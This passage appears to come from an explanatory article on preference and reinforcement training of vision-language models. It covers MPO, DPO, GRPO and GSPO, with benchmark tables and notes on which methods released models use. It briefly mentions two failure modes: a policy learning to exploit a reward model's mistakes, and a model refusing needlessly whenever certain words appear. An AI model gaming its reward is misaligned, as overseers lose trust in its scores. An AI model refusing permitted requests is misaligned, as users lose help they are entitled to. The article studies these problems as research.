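The weights $w$ balance the terms, and $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and the rejected answer. The middle term concerns absolute quality and pushes the chosen answer's reward above a threshold $\delta$ and the rejected answer's below it. The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss per token.

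The chosen half of the quality term resembles mDPO's anchor, except that $\delta$ is a running average of past rewards. In the earlier example, both broccoli answers became less likely and their rewards fell to −0.5 and −1.5. If $\delta$ has also fallen, to −1, the quality term is 0.95, lower than its starting value of 1.39, so it doesn't prevent a general decline. The fine-tuning term discourages such a decline, because it rises from 1.0 to 1.125 as the 40-token answer's log-probability falls from −40 to −45.

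The dataset has about 3 million pairs. For questions with a known answer, the model writes several solutions, and the method pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. For open questions, the method pairs a good answer with a version whose second half the model wrote without the image. The table compares MPO with fine-tuning on the same chosen answers, both applied to the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2. The model reasons step by step before answering, and higher scores are better.

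| Training | M3CoT (science and common sense) | MathVista (maths with images) | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 56.8 | 82.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 67.8 | 64.2 | 84.0 |
| MPO | 79.2 | 67.0 | 88.1 |

Fine-tuning alone provides 7.4 of the 10.2 points gained on MathVista. The contrast with rejected answers matters more on M3CoT, which also supplied some of the training questions.

### Effects of the loss and of the rejected answers

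Wang, Chen and colleagues compared losses on M3CoT and found that nearly all preference methods beat fine-tuning. With plain DPO, however, the model gained little or nothing from reasoning step by step instead of answering directly. Adding the fine-tuning loss fixed this for DPO and its variants. Letting the reference model follow the policy gave much worse results with step-by-step reasoning, although Meta had good results with this approach on Llama 3.

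Another experiment kept RLAIF-V's questions and chosen answers and changed only the rejected ones. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 18.4% before training. It fell to 10.5% with rejected answers made by POVID's method, 7.6% with rejected answers finished without the image, and 7.3% with RLAIF-V's own rejected answers. The last two results are nearly equal, but finishing an answer without the image takes only 58% as many tokens per pair as RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checks.

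Yu, Hong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that whether DPO helps at all can depend on the data. The same model got worse when trained on pairs based on the final answer and better when trained on pairs based on rubrics. Better judging probably explains part of the difference. Across five tests of agreement with known preferences, rubrics raised their open judge's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.8%, about level with GPT-5.4.

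### Online training with GRPO

In online reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers throughout training. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed from PPO. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

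where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

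Writing the answers takes the most time and is much slower than scoring stored ones. DPO can also reuse the same answers for several models.

In return, the policy can explore, and the next rewards reflect any new solution method or undesirable behaviour that emerges. GRPO can't reward a correct answer that the policy never generates, whereas DPO can train on one from a person or a stronger model, with the difficulties described in the section on the reference model.

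GRPO is simplest to use when a rule can check the answers. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) lists suitable tasks, including maths, code, questions about charts, counting and locating objects. An open-ended description of a photograph has no single right answer, but a reward model can score it. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes mixing such scores with rule-based rewards in one training run. The policy may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DPO on pairs from a faulty judge also teaches the judge's errors, but the policy can't find new ones to exploit during training.

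### Offline training before online training

*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses MPO as a low-compute first stage before online training with GSPO, a method related to GRPO that compares probabilities over whole answers. MPO uses about 200,000 pairs. GSPO uses about 70,000 questions, mostly those the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, so that most groups of sampled answers contain both right and wrong ones. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's average score over seven tests of reasoning and maths.

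| Training after fine-tuning | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | 300 | 56.3 |
| GSPO, one round | 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two rounds | 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 |

MPO achieves almost three quarters of the gain from one round of GSPO in about a twentieth of the time, though MPO's 300 hours probably exclude generating the pairs, which already existed. Running MPO first also adds 3.0 points to the result of one GSPO round. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest this is because a better starting model produces better answers for online training. Across eight model sizes, MPO added 1.7 to 3.7 points, and GSPO then added 2.9 to 9.6.

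These runs use the same model but different data, so they can't show which loss would improve the model more if both used the same answers. The tests also suit GSPO, since most of their questions have definite answers, and they give little evidence about hallucination in long descriptions. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compares three methods starting from the same Qwen3-VL checkpoint with equal computation, but all three are online. Mistral's comparison of offline and online DPO for Voxtral comes closer, and it found that online DPO, which trains on fresh answers, improved the grades more.

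### What released models use

The Qwen models show how practice has changed. Qwen2.5-VL, from February 2025, was fine-tuned and then trained with DPO in a single pass through the preference data. Qwen3-VL, its successor nine months later, had no DPO stage, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). After fine-tuning, it was trained on a stronger model's text answers and then with online reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths, reading text in images and following instructions.

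Other developers combined DPO with reinforcement learning in 2025. The *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with DPO on the model's own answers, with an added fine-tuning loss, and then with GRPO. The DPO stage trained the whole model, including the image encoder, while the GRPO stage trained only the language model. Meta also used both DPO and reinforcement learning for Llama 4, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

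Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, trained Keye-VL on preference pairs both before and after online reinforcement learning. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes MPO on about 580,000 examples, then GRPO, then more rounds of MPO to correct repetition and faulty reasoning. For these last rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt. Rules checked them for repetition and format, and other models judged the rest. Such pairs can target a specific fault after reinforcement learning, even if no rule can check the whole answer.

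Online methods have a larger role in 2026. *LoopVL* (2026) goes straight from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks in which the model acts as an agent. It also uses on-policy distillation, in which a model writes answers and learns from a stronger model's predictions on them. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* describes the same general movement from preference training towards reasoning and distillation.

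This shift happened partly because developers now put much of their effort into maths, code and agent tasks, where checking a result is often easier than comparing two descriptions. The shift doesn't show that online methods are better at preventing hallucination.

### Safety training

Developers also use preference pairs to teach models to handle dangerous requests, but there is little evidence of how well this works for image models. Safety is one of eight areas in Keye-VL's final MPO rounds, so we can't tell from the model's overall scores what the safety pairs contributed. The MM-RLHF experiments reduced unsafe behaviour, but they didn't isolate the effect of DPO either (see the section on $\beta$). A controlled test would train two copies of an image model on the same prompts, one with DPO and the other with fine-tuning, then count both unsafe answers and needless refusals. There seems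 to be no recent experiment of this kind.

The result is hard to predict from theory. In Razin and colleagues' text experiment, DPO on pairs meant to encourage refusals made the model refuse less often. Images add another difficulty because the same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on the picture. The model should answer "How do I make this?" if the photograph shows a cake and refuse if it shows a bomb. With ordinary answer pairs, the policy could lower the loss by refusing whenever the prompt contains certain words. Pairs that keep the question and swap the photograph would remove that shortcut, provided the dataset includes both the helpful answer for the cake and the refusal for the bomb.
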